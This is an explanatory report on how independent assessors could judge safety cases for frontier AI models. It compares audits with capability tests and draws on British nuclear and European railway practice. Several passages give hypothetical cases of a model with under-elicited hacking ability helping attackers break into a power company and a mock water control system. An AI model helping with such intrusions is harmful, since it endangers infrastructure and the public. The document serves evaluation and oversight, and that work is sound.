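# Independent assessment of AI safety cases by argument review and testing

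## Safety cases, audits and capability tests

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator then decides whether the system may go ahead. The nuclear power, offshore oil and rail industries have used safety cases for decades. Since 2024 researchers and companies have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Here the developer is the company that builds the AI system and writes its safety case, and the assessor is the person or team, independent of the case's authors, who judges it.

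### Claim, argument and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and the scope within which the argument holds. The objective has to be an outcome. The paper's example is keeping the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. Following a design standard or testing with the best available techniques can support a safety case but cannot be its objective, because a developer could do either and still have an unsafe system. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the system is considered unsafe until the argument is persuasive.

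*Safety cases*, a guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation issued to its inspectors in June 2026, defines the claims, arguments and evidence that make up a safety case. Claims are assertions that the safety case must show to be true with appropriate confidence. Arguments are the reasoning that connects the claims to the evidence. Evidence is the supporting facts and information, which for a reactor might include test results, engineering calculations and operating experience.

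An AI example makes the division clearer. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out an inability argument about cyberattacks, that is, a safety case that rests on the model being unable to cause the harm in question, even with no safeguards around it. One branch of it, simplified, goes as follows:

- Claim: the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer deploys it.
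- Argument: a model that cannot help with the easiest harmful attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones. One of the easiest would be a technical non-expert using the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
- Narrower claim: the model cannot raise that non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
- Argument: exercises can stand in for real attacks. In a "capture the flag" exercise the player has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden string of text. A model that does badly at these would do badly at the real thing.
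- Evidence: the model scored no higher on the exercises than an apprentice does.

Only the last line is a measurement. The rest is inference, which assumes that the developer picked the right attacks, that the exercises resemble them, and that the testers brought out the model's full ability. Bringing out that ability is called elicitation, and it includes better prompts, software tools, extra training on similar tasks (fine-tuning) and more attempts. With weak elicitation, a capable model gets a low score. Goemans and colleagues call a specific reason to doubt part of the case a defeater, and they list several against their own template. For example, testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly, or a hostile state might fine-tune the model on a private database of software vulnerabilities and get better results than any tester could.

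The argument is the part most easily left out. The same template contains a claim that the model poses no risk of novel kinds of cyberattack. The evidence directly beneath it is that the developer monitors for new attacks and has plans for revising the case and taking the model offline. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that no argument connects the evidence to the claim. The objection is fair, because monitoring might limit the damage from a new kind of attack but doesn't show that the model couldn't help anyone invent one.

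### From prescriptive rules to the operator's own argument

Safety cases developed in industries that had traditionally assured safety by following detailed rules. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), a short history by a manager in a government offshore safety section, gives a typical example from 1965, a rule that nobody could use a power press after its tools were set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. Wilkinson notes that such rules, when backed by active inspectors, were widely reputed to have cut power-press accidents dramatically. But whoever writes such a rule must know the hazard in advance, which is plausible for a power press but much less so for a one-off chemical plant or reactor. Under the alternative, goal-setting regulation, the law states what the operator must achieve, and the operator decides how to achieve it and justifies that decision.

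In 1972 a British inquiry under Lord Robens stated the general principle behind safety cases, that whoever creates a risk is responsible for controlling it. The nuclear industry was already using them. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 required every plant to hold a licence, and an adequate safety case is a standard condition of that licence. Feakins and colleagues date the first formal safety cases to the same year. In other industries, similar requirements followed disasters. An explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and an environmental disaster occurred at Seveso in Italy in 1976. Seveso led to a European directive, and from 1984 British regulations required manufacturers to assess their own major hazards in a written safety report.

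The offshore oil and gas industry was late to adopt safety cases. In July 1988, fire and explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 men, and Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation. Regulations introduced this requirement in 1992. Operating an installation without a case that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has accepted is an offence, according to HSE's *Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 Post Implementation Review* (2020).

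Wilkinson thinks most of the benefit comes from preparing the case, because it forces operators to study their own plant. While writing a case for a 1970s platform, one operator found long stretches of pressure-relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing this. He also reports that regulators regularly found a mismatch between the case and the installation. Some well-run installations had poor safety cases, and some poor installations had flattering ones. There is little hard evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Buhl and colleagues say that practitioners mostly consider them effective, while critics argue that they create a false sense of assurance, since an adequate case is very hard to write and about as hard to review.

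### The idea reaches AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) was an early framework for applying safety cases to advanced AI. It sorts the possible arguments into four categories. An inability argument, as in the cyber example, is that the model can't cause the harm. A control argument is that measures around the model prevent the harm. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but reliably won't. In a deference argument, humans rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these categories in order as models became more powerful, so an inability argument that was reasonable for a 2024 model may be unavailable for its successors.

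The same year, the UK's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute, AISI, in February 2025) started a programme of safety case "sketches" for models more advanced than any that existed then. AISI noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both included something like a safety case in their plans for high-capability models. Developers have since begun to publish safety cases and risk reports.

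Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think that much was lost when safety cases were carried over from their field to AI. In safety engineering, work on the case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases have mostly been arguments, made at the point of release, that testing found nothing bad enough to stop it. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because the test flights succeeded. They also warn of "paper safety", their field's term for cases that merely rubber-stamp a system. If an AI safety case relies this heavily on tests, an assessor has to evaluate those tests to judge the case.

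### What an audit yields and what a capability evaluation yields

An outside assessor can follow the model of two existing practices, one of which is the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. The auditor issues an audit opinion, which is a signed conclusion, reached by a stated procedure against stated criteria, that another competent person could check from the records.

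A verifiable opinion is a verdict whose criteria, evidence and reasoning are recorded well enough for a second assessor to retrace it and, if they disagree, identify the step they dispute. This property is valuable, and an assessment could have it without being a formal audit. A verifiable opinion can still be wrong, since two careful people can follow the same records to the same mistake.

The other practice is the capability evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do, here mainly what harm it could do or help with. It produces a measurement under particular conditions, such as the share of a set of hacking exercises that the model solved with certain tools and a certain number of attempts. Such a test is useful because the result comes from the model's behaviour rather than the developer's account of it, and a more dangerous model should get a more worrying result.

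Hazard sensitivity is the degree to which an assessment's result would change if the system were more dangerous. The comparison only works if everything else stays fixed, including the quality of the developer's paperwork. In the simplest case, where a system is either dangerous or safe and the verdict is either adverse or favourable, one could write it as

$$H = P(\text{adverse} \mid \text{dangerous}) - P(\text{adverse} \mid \text{safe})$$

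Two examples with invented numbers show how $H$ works. If an assessor rejects 5% of safety cases because of missing documents, regardless of how dangerous the model is, $H$ is zero. If a test flags 70% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, $H$ is 0.6. Nobody can currently estimate these probabilities with much confidence for catastrophic harms, but the definition is still useful because it focuses attention on whether the verdict would have been different if the model had been more dangerous.

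Each practice has its characteristic property only when it is done well. An audit with vague criteria and incomplete records isn't verifiable, and a capability evaluation with weak elicitation isn't very hazard-sensitive, because dangerous models will fail the tasks along with harmless ones.

Brundage and colleagues would include both activities in frontier AI auditing, which they define as covering verification (confirming whether a specific claim is true) and evaluation of the developer's systems and practices. They worry that without high standards, auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". They also argue that isolated tests of a model cannot settle every safety claim, because risk also depends on the company's computing hardware and governance. That is a good reason to do both kinds of work, but an assessor who does both won't necessarily reach a single verdict that has both properties.

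### Perfect records, and a finding nobody can place

Suppose a developer submits the cyber inability argument above. The assessor checks that the developer tested the version it plans to release, that the reported scores match the logs, that the tests followed company policy, and that the right people signed off. The assessor reports that everything is in order. But company policy allowed the model only a few attempts at each exercise and no fine-tuning. After release, a criminal group gives the model better tools and more attempts, and finds that it can help them break into a power company.

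That opinion's hazard sensitivity was close to zero, because a harmless model would have led to the same tidy file and the same verdict. This was so even though every sentence of the opinion was true, and a second assessor could have retraced it and would have signed it too.

An auditor might reply that the audit would have caught the problem if its criteria had required adequate elicitation. This seems right, but an assessor would then have to judge whether the elicitation was adequate. Whether a few attempts without fine-tuning are enough is a technical question about the model, and an assessor can't answer it by checking that the developer followed its own policy.

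Something similar has happened outside AI. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan with 14 service personnel, and Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review severely criticised its safety case. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation reproduces shortcomings from the review for its own inspectors, including that audits of safety cases "tend to look at the process rather than the substance". The parallel isn't exact, since the Nimrod's safety case was itself poor, but an audit confined to process would have had trouble telling it from a good one.

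Suppose instead that a gifted independent tester spends a week with the model and gets it to take over a mock-up of a water company's control system. The finding is real, and a harmless model could not have done this. The tester sends the developer a two-page account with a screen recording.

It is unclear which claim the finding refutes. In the safety case, the developer claimed that the model could not raise a technical non-expert to the level of an apprentice, but the tester is a specialist and gave the model hints. The finding may instead count against the claim that the developer had identified all the attacks that matter. Or the mock-up may have been easier to attack than any real water company, in which case the finding refutes nothing. The account also omits the prompts, the number of failed attempts and the computing budget, so nobody can tell whether another tester would find the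 same thing. In mid-2026 AISI reported that raising the cap on the computing power AI agents may use in a test changes their measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve, so the budget alone could matter a great deal. The developer can therefore call the result a fluke, the tester can call it a disaster, and a board that has to decide about release on Friday cannot tell who is right.

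Verifiability depends on what the assessor fixes in advance and writes down. Whether an assessment is sensitive to hazards depends on whether the assessor tests the model itself, and tests it hard enough, which often means departing from the plan when something unexpected appears. The two properties conflict in practice, though nothing in their definitions rules out having both. It is still unclear whether the assessor of an AI safety case can deliver one verdict with both properties, and what access, skills, time and methods that would take.

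## How Britain's nuclear regulator assesses a safety case

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) publishes the guides that its inspectors use to judge safety cases. An inspector's verdict usually helps ONR decide whether an operator may start, change or stop an activity on a licensed site. Inspectors mostly review documents, but they still have to distinguish a dangerous plant from a safe one, so their assessments may show how a verdict can be both verifiable and sensitive to hazard.

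*Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022) sets out the general procedure for assessing a case. Dallas, a principal inspector at ONR, doesn't present it as the only one.

### Before the inspector reads the case

The operator's safety committees, peer reviewers and internal independent assessors should have examined and accepted the case before ONR starts. If time is short, ONR may work alongside that internal review, but its final assessment has to rest on the version that the operator approved. The operator goes first because an inspector who corrects drafts gradually becomes a co-author, leaving nobody independent to judge the result. Dallas applies the same thinking when an operator asks what would satisfy an inspector's concern. The inspector can explain the legal duty and point to good practice, but the operator is responsible for the solution.

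The inspector then makes an initial check of whether the case is fit to assess. Warning signs include a mass of evidence with very little argument and a long argument with little evidence. Dallas tells inspectors not to be "unduly reticent" about rejecting a case that fails to demonstrate its conclusion, though they should remember that operators write cases for their own staff, not for the regulator.

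The inspector must also establish why ONR wants the assessment, what it covers, and whether he or she is competent to do it. Boundaries between specialists need attention, because two inspectors can each assume the other will cover a point that lies between their fields. An operator's urgency may affect which case ONR takes up first, but it should not affect how widely or deeply the inspector looks.

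Next, before reading much of the case, the inspector works out which topics, legal requirements and good practice it ought to cover. Suppose the case concerns a pond that keeps spent fuel cool, and the operator lists six ways in which the pond could lose water. An inspector who starts with that list will probably check only those six, but one who has already made an independent list may notice that a seventh is missing. Dallas considers omissions often the most serious shortcomings, and the text of a case rarely gives any sign of them. Comparing the case with the inspector's own list also reveals the operator's unstated assumptions, which the inspector should then test. The inspector should repeat the exercise after learning more about the plant, and record any change of plan.

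### Broad at the top, deep in a few places

For a large safety case, the inspector reads the highest-level claims and arguments broadly and then examines samples in detail. Most samples come from areas that are significant for safety, novel or very uncertain, because a weakness there could be serious. A few come from less important areas.

Dallas recommends the "deep thin slice" as a powerful technique, in which the inspector picks a narrow topic and follows it through every layer of the case. ONR's *Safety cases* guide gives the example of a claim that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to radioactive release in normal operation and in anticipated faults. An inspector might follow this claim to an argument about the highest temperature the fuel can reach, then to the calculation of that temperature, then to the report that validated the computer code, and then to the experiments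 behind the validation. The first three levels can look sound even though the experiments used a different kind of fuel.

For inspections, three or four samples are generally enough, according to Dallas, and the inspector should choose them so that the operator can't offer its best work. When time runs short, the inspector takes fewer samples and keeps the depth of each. Four samples sounds like very few. If a share $p$ of the threads in a case have some weakness, and the inspector picks four at random from a large number, the chance of hitting it at least once is

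$$1 - (1-p)^4$$

If half the threads are affected, the chance of sampling at least one of them is about 94%. If one in ten is affected, it is only 34%. So a handful of slices will probably expose an operator's bad habits but is likely to miss an isolated mistake. This fits Dallas's claim that the method reveals generic weaknesses. It also shows why inspectors aim most samples at the important parts instead of drawing them at random. When a slice reveals a weakness, Dallas advises looking for it in further samples, since it is unlikely to be the only instance. Those samples need only be checked for that weakness.

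At some point the operator will expect the inspector to accept an assurance given in a meeting, with no document to support it. If the point matters to the judgement, the inspector should ask for the evidence. If none exists, the inspector can still accept the assurance under certain conditions, for example if the case would stand without it, or if it is a plain matter of fact on which the speaker is personally competent and informed. The record should name the person who gave the assurance. For anything central to the case, the operator has to produce evidence, even if that means repeating the original work to document it.

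The steps so far examine only documents, but equipment may differ from the design, and staff may not follow the procedures in the case. The inspector should therefore check the case's claims against the plant, preferably by visiting it. The check should target specific features that the case relies on, because a general tour would prove little. If the operator isn't doing what the case describes, the matter goes to the site inspector for possible enforcement action. This check gives the assessment much of its hazard sensitivity, because a corroded valve can change the verdict even when its documents are in order.

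### What counts as adequate

The law seldom gives inspectors a numerical limit to check against. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually express this as a duty to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. Roughly, an operator has to keep adding protection until the next improvement would cost far more than the reduction in risk justifies.

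Inspectors judge this by comparing the case with relevant good practice, meaning practice that someone has already assessed and judged to meet the duty in question. Working it out from first principles for every pump and cable would be impractical. The main written sources for nuclear safety are ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) and the technical guides that support them. An operator may depart from good practice if it can show that its alternative reaches the same goal. The inspector's report must state explicitly how far the case meets each relevant practice, and a general remark that the operator has met the intent of the principles isn't enough.

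ONR also uses numerical risk boundaries, mainly to direct attention. Those in its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft, come from older British guidance on tolerable risk. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is unacceptable. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both. An old plant that exceeds ONR's limits may keep running only if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term. Inspectors should then look for a clear plan to reduce the risk.

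Relevant good practice makes a verdict easier to verify, because a second inspector can compare the case with the same practice. ONR also expects inspectors to keep records good enough to show years later, in court or at an inquiry after an accident, that a reasonable person with the right qualifications would have reached the same judgement. How sensitive the verdict is to hazard depends on how well the practice tracks danger. Engineers have long experience of how steel pressure vessels fail, but for something new there may be no practice to compare with, and ONR treats good practice from other circumstances as only a starting point.

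ONR has a rule for equipment with no reliability data, and its *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) repeats the rule for software. Under this rule, the operator should examine all relevant scientific and technical issues, look at precedents from comparable circumstances, and keep reviewing new developments. For complex items, it should also obtain an independent third-party assessment where warranted. Developers of frontier AI are in much the same position but have fewer precedents.

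### Green, amber and red

At the end of a formal assessment, the inspector gives the case the rating that fits best overall. ONR expects most operators to score mainly green.

| Rating | Typical findings | Effect on permission |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The case generally meets relevant good practice, with minor shortfalls at most | The inspector recommends granting it |
| Amber | A significant shortfall against good practice, or a significant or systematic failure in the quality of the case | ONR considers withholding it |
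| Red | Major inadequacies that need prompt intervention, or a clear gap in the protection of workers or the public | ONR withholds it, and if the case was meant to justify continued operation, directs the operator to shut down |

The rating applies to the case as the operator formally submitted it. Suppose a case doesn't analyse a fire in a cable room. The inspector objects, the operator spends four months on the analysis and moves some cables, and ONR grants permission. The activity may be safe, but the case still gets an amber rating because the operator's internal review should have caught the omission. Dallas wants the regulator's follow-up to target that review. Answers to simple requests for clarification don't affect the rating, and inspectors don't rate drafts.

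This lets ONR base permission on whether the activity is acceptable now, and the rating on how much of the work the regulator had to prompt. If ONR rated the improved version, an operator with a poor review process could get a green rating every time by letting inspectors find its mistakes.

However, a rating reflects how the safety case is managed as well as how dangerous the plant is. Submitting a case or its promised improvements well after the agreed date counts towards amber, as do failures in the arrangements for keeping the case up to date. These failings may point to a badly run organisation, but they could give a harmless plant and a dangerous one the same colour, so readers need the findings behind the rating to judge the danger.

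### Nimrod and the badly made case

Inspectors can mark a safety case down for poor quality only if they recognise the problems, and some bad cases look impressive. ONR uses the 2009 Nimrod review to teach inspectors what to look for. An appendix to its *Safety cases* guide lists a dozen shortcomings the review found in safety cases, including the complaint about audits of process. ONR also tells inspectors to read the relevant chapters of the review.

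Several of the other shortcomings help explain why a process audit would have missed the trouble. Organisations routinely paid outside consultants to write their safety cases, and some of those consultants may never have seen the type of aircraft they were writing about. Operators at the Nimrod's base, RAF Kinloss, didn't know that its original safety case existed, and the only computer terminal with full access to it was at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton. People writing such cases also set out to argue that the aircraft was safe and didn't look for reasons why it might not be, which made the case a self-fulfilling prophecy. An auditor who asked whether a qualified contractor had produced the document, and whether it followed the agreed template, could have answered yes to both questions.

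The appendix also lists seven "traps" from an article by Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, which the review endorsed. One is the "apologetic" case, whose authors explain away a known defect because redesign would be too expensive. Another is an imbalance of skills. A project needs someone who can build the argument and someone who can attack it, but too often the second person is missing. Kelly also warned against the illusion of pictures, the false confidence people get from large, colourful diagrams of claims and evidence.

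The main text of ONR's guide, which draws on the review's recommendations, lists nine qualities of an adequate safety case, with symptoms of trouble for each. For instance, a case should be balanced, and one symptom of imbalance is a "good news culture" in which authors play down difficulties. A case should also be accurate, and it is not if it describes an ageing plant as originally designed instead of in its current condition. The procedure in Dallas's guide helps guard against the same faults. An inspector with prior expectations is harder to mislead with a self-fulfilling argument, and one who follows a slice of the case down to the experiments examines substance rather than process.

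The regulator still worries that safety cases are too long, a problem the Nimrod safety case also had. When ONR reissued the guide in June 2026, it merged two older guides and cut the repetition. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (ONR, 2026), Colin Tait, ONR's deputy director for capability and standards, said the aim was to return safety cases to their original purpose as a practical tool for operators to manage risk.

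### A two-part rule for software

So far the inspector has mostly judged evidence that the operator supplied. For software that protects a reactor, ONR asks for more, in a single rule that combines argument and testing.

A reactor protection system monitors the reactor and shuts it down if something goes wrong. Engineers can estimate how often a relay or a pump will fail from records of similar parts wearing out. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails when a particular combination of inputs reaches a mistake that was there from the start, and any copy of the program will fail in the same way. The 2014 principles therefore call for two lines of support, which ONR explains at length in its guide to computer-based safety systems.

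The first line is "production excellence", a demonstration that the developers did every stage of the work well, from the specification to the finished system. It covers design practice, quality management and testing of every system function. People who had no part in specifying or designing the system should check it against its specification before installation. After installation, the operator has to demonstrate that it works with the plant.

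The second line consists of independent confidence-building measures. A team independent of the suppliers should completely check the final production software, preferably using different methods from theirs. The team should thoroughly analyse the product, check how the developers made it, and assess the testing programme. ONR also highly recommends statistical testing, which can contribute to either line. Testers run many simulated demands and infer a failure rate from the results.

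The second line can undermine the first. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the operator has to do more than fix them, because so many faults cast doubt on the claim that production was excellent. Where the production process has known weaknesses, the operator has to add compensating measures and justify their effectiveness.

The team must be independent of the system's suppliers, but the operator may hire it and remains responsible for the demonstration. ONR then judges the whole package. The person who signs the verdict therefore need not run the tests, but must know whether a suitable outsider ran them properly.

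ONR also limits the reliability that an operator can claim for a computer-based system, measured as the probability that the system fails when the reactor needs it. Without a sufficiently robust justification, the operator should claim no better than about 3 failures in 10 demands. Even with the full two-part demonstration, the best claim that ONR currently considers justifiable for any single computer-based safety system is 1 failure in 10,000 demands, although better techniques might one day support a stronger claim. If a safety case relies on several low-integrity computer systems in one accident sequence, their combined claim should be no better than about 1 failure in 10 demands.

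An example with partly invented numbers shows how much the cap matters. Suppose that a certain fault occurs about once in 100 years, and that it would kill at least 100 people if the protection system failed to respond. A software system at the cap would reduce the yearly frequency of that accident to

$$10^{-2} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-6}$$

or one in a million. In the 2026 draft, ONR's upper limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people is 1 in 100,000 per year for a whole site, and the level below which it would stop pressing for improvements is 1 in 10 million. So this one fault would be within the limit but ten times too frequent for inspectors to leave alone. The obvious remedy is a second protection system of a different kind. Where the most important safety functions need diverse systems and one of them is computer-based, ONR expects another to work without a computer.

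The regulator is still cautious about these figures. It notes that an international standard describes software reliability as usually a qualitative measure. It wants the case for the software to rest mainly on engineering analysis of the design and code, with statistics in support.

### Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C

The Sizewell B reactor in Suffolk has this kind of arrangement, with a computer-based primary protection system and a secondary system that doesn't use computers. Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a parliamentary record from before the reactor started up, records a minister's assurance that nuclear inspectors would not consent to the software being used until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. The inspectorate, then part of the Health and Safety Executive, also published its requirements for the software, so outsiders could see the criteria before it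 made its decision.

The primary system has four parallel channels, called guardlines, that feed into a vote (Wilson, *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station*). Voting protects against a broken sensor or circuit board in one channel, but not against a programming error that all four share, so the code itself needed scrutiny.

Independent scrutiny of the Sizewell B software included analysis with MALPAS, a set of tools for examining a program mathematically without running it. The operator's side also had the equipment tested by running it. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a test programme planned for the second half of 1992 on a representative set of the equipment, using a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates. The paper dates from that September, so it covers the set-up of the tests and their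 place in the safety justification, but not the final results.

Mathematical analysis can find an error on a path through the program that no tester thought to try, while running the real equipment can reveal a hardware or timing fault that the program text wouldn't show.

Hinkley Point C, the two-reactor station under construction in Somerset, uses the same combination. The engineering firm Atkins (2020) announced that it would independently evaluate the protection software with MALPAS by formal proof, a mathematical demonstration that the code does what its specification requires. It expected the proof to be the largest yet completed with those tools. The work was to begin with a trial analysis to settle the methods. Nuclear Engineering International's *Atkins to verify the safety of reactor protection software* (2020) adds that the check has to be complete before any fuel goes into the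 reactors.

Meanwhile, functional testing was under way at a facility of the supplier, Framatome, in Erlangen, Germany. ONR inspected the testing there in March 2024. In its summary, ONR (2024) describes the protection system as large and complex and notes that testing has a significant role in the system's safety justification. The inspectors were there to sample evidence about how the company managed its test procedures and complied with licence conditions, not to run their own tests.

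According to that summary, the tests under way were on version 1 of the protection system, although version 2 was effectively the one for delivery to the site. Tests on an early version can find faults while there is time to fix them, but they can't complete the case. The independent team has to check the final production software, and a change between versions may introduce a fault that the earlier tests could not have found.

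### What the 2026 draft would change

ONR is now rewriting its safety assessment principles. It published a draft in July 2026 and took comments until 18 September. ONR's *Safety assessment principles consultation 2026* (2026) gives December as the target for the final version.

Under the new principle on software, which is much shorter than the old one, operators should take "appropriate measures" to manage the risk of systematic faults. The explanation beneath it keeps the outline of the two-part rule, good production and independent assessment, and allows the extent of the assessment to vary with the reliability claimed. But the software principle no longer mentions testing. It omits the comprehensive programme that checks every function, the complete independent check of the final software, and the recommendation of statistical testing. In the consultation document that accompanies the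 draft, ONR (2026) explains the change as an update to modern terminology and gives the example of programmable chips, which the phrase "computer-based" might seem to exclude.

ONR still values testing. A separate principle in the draft calls for a programme to confirm that safety equipment will work in all conditions, with a physical demonstration where practical. ONR also wants to keep short principles separate from detailed guidance, and the 2023 software guide, which contains the full rule, remains in place. However, that guide is due for review in December 2026. If the detail is removed there too, inspectors will have less guidance to cite when an operator offers a well-documented production process but limited testing.

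The existing principles contain "basic safety objectives", levels of risk so low that regulators have little reason to ask for more. The draft also renames these "regulatory focus levels" and raises several of the radiation doses, for example from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year for a person off the site. Under the draft, inspectors should not seek further improvements below these levels.

This only applies if the operator's risk estimate is credible, so an inspector must still examine the estimate before relying on it. Where the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain, the draft allows inspectors to focus on the hazard itself, meaning the harm that could result if the plant's protection failed.

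## How independent assessors judge changes to a railway

On European railways, the organisation that wants to make a change normally appoints its own assessor, receives the assessor's report and decides how to respond, whereas a nuclear inspector works for a regulator that can refuse permission. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out the railway arrangement as part of a common safety method for changes, including new equipment, new ways of operating and reorganisations that could affect operations or maintenance.

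Britain kept the regulation in its own law after leaving the European Union. *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024), guidance from the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), explains the British version. The main difference is that British and EU assessors no longer recognise each other's work.

### Which changes need an assessor

The regulation's term for the organisation making the change is the proposer. This is usually a train operator or the company that manages the track and signals, though it can be a manufacturer. If the change could affect safety, the proposer decides by expert judgement whether it is significant, considering:

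- the credible worst case if the changed system fails
- how novel the change is, for the industry or just for this organisation
- how complex it is
- whether anyone could monitor it over its whole life and step in
- whether the proposer could go back to the old system
- whether it adds up to something significant when combined with other recent changes.

The criteria for a significant change have no thresholds, and none takes priority. ORR gives replacing fixed signals with a system in the driver's cab as an example of a significant change. A proposer can't avoid the rules by splitting a significant change into several small ones.

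Only a significant change requires the full process and an independent assessor. For any other change, the proposer records why it judged the change not to be significant and manages the risk under other safety law. The assessor can't question that judgement, although ORR may check how the proposer reached it. This looks like a weak point, since the organisation that would pay for an assessment also decides whether it needs one. An equivalent rule for AI would let a developer decide whether a newly fine-tuned model was different enough to need assessing.

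### What the proposer produces and what the assessor checks

Suppose a railway wants to send speed limits to trains by radio instead of using trackside signs. The proposer first defines the system, including the radio equipment, the trains and the staff who enter the limits. It then looks for hazards, such as a train never receiving a limit.

The proposer can show that this risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one already proven in use, or by estimating the risk explicitly. The safety measures the proposer chooses become safety requirements. For example, one requirement might be that staff can see which limits the system is sending. The proposer must then show that the finished system meets the requirements.

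| What the proposer produces | What the assessor does |
|---|---|
| A system definition, with functions, boundaries, interfaces and assumptions | Uses it to understand the change and choose areas for close examination |
| A hazard record, with all reasonably foreseeable hazards and who must control each | Checks that the proposer's method would find the hazards, and that each has an owner |
| An evaluation of the risks, leading to safety requirements | Checks that the proposer evaluated them correctly, without dictating which of the three approaches it uses |
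| Proof that the system meets the safety requirements | Checks both the approach to the proof and the proof itself |

The European Commission defines the assessor's task as judging, "based on evidence", whether a system can fulfil its safety requirements. The detailed duties focus on the proposer's work rather than on the system directly. The assessor must understand the change from the proposer's documents, and assess the proposer's safety and quality processes and how it applied them. The assessor must also judge whether those processes produced suitable results.

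Jovicic's *Explanatory Note on the CSM Assessment Body in Regulation (EU) N°402/2013*, a guide from the EU's railway agency, describes how to assess a change. The assessor should start early, while the proposer can still fix problems cheaply, and should rank the risks without relying on the proposer's ranking. The assessor should
thoroughly examine anything that could lead to a collision or derailment. As in ONR's method, the assessor follows samples through every layer of the work. The proposer doesn't need to know the detailed plan, because it might then concentrate on the areas the assessor intends to examine.

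The assessor also logs every problem and tracks it until the proposer resolves it or the assessor reports it as still open. Like a nuclear inspector, the assessor leaves design choices to the proposer.

### Who receives the report and who is responsible

The safety assessment report goes to the proposer. It contains the assessment plan, the scope and limitations of the work, any failures to comply and the assessor's conclusions. According to Jovicic, the conclusions must state clearly whether the proposer applied the process correctly and whether the results will let the change fulfil its safety requirements. They should also identify any conditions on safe use.

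A proposer that disagrees with part of the report can still go ahead, but it has to justify and document its disagreement. It then signs a declaration that all identified hazards and their risks are controlled to an acceptable level, so it remains responsible throughout.

The assessor doesn't license anything, and some changes, such as new types of train, also need authorisation from a national safety authority. Under the EU regulation, the authority must accept the proposer's declaration, and it can demand further checks only if it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk.

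The railway assessor works alongside the project, whereas ONR's inspectors mostly judge a finished case. The assessor reports on how the proposer managed the risks as well as on the results. It may be a private firm or a unit inside the proposer's own organisation, provided that it holds accreditation or equivalent official recognition and had no part in designing, building, operating or maintaining the system. Jovicic defends internal assessors, arguing that some railway specialisms have so few experts that a knowledgeable insider may do a better job than a fully independent outsider.

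Under the regulation, a later assessor must not call a finished report into question if the system will operate under the same conditions and equivalent risk criteria apply. With the proposer's permission, the later assessor can see the full plan and the log of problems, which should make it easy to see how the first assessor reached a verdict. But the rule discourages anyone from redoing the work, so a mistake in the first assessment could spread to every railway that buys the same product.

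### Test evidence in a signalling safety case

Signalling suppliers present their proof of compliance in safety cases, and European standards specify what these should contain. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes three levels of case. A generic product case covers a reusable component, such as a server. A generic application case covers a set of components for one type of use. A specific application case covers the installation on a particular line.

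For software, the supplier turns the client's needs into system requirements, then software requirements, then code, and checks each stage against the one before. Testers then work through the same stages in reverse, from individual modules to the complete system. The standards require this process because nobody can test every combination of inputs to a complex program.

The required failure rates are also too low to establish by testing. Under the regulation's design targets, a proposer doesn't have to reduce the risk further if it has shown that a failure that could directly cause an accident with many deaths will occur no more than once in a billion operating hours. Suppose that failures occur at random at a constant rate, and that testers want a long enough run without failures to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. They would need a run of length $T$, where

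$$e^{-10^{-9}\,T} = 0.05, \qquad T \approx 3 \times 10^{9}\ \text{hours}$$

This is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once. That is consistent with ORR's view that a good service record is unlikely to be enough to prove that a system of this kind is safe. The proposer also needs evidence of sound engineering.

Tests can reveal that a design or program is wrong, but neither the regulation nor Jovicic's guide directs the assessor to run any. Jovicic suggests document reviews, audits, interviews, observations and sampling, so an assessor could watch the supplier's tests or rely on the written results.

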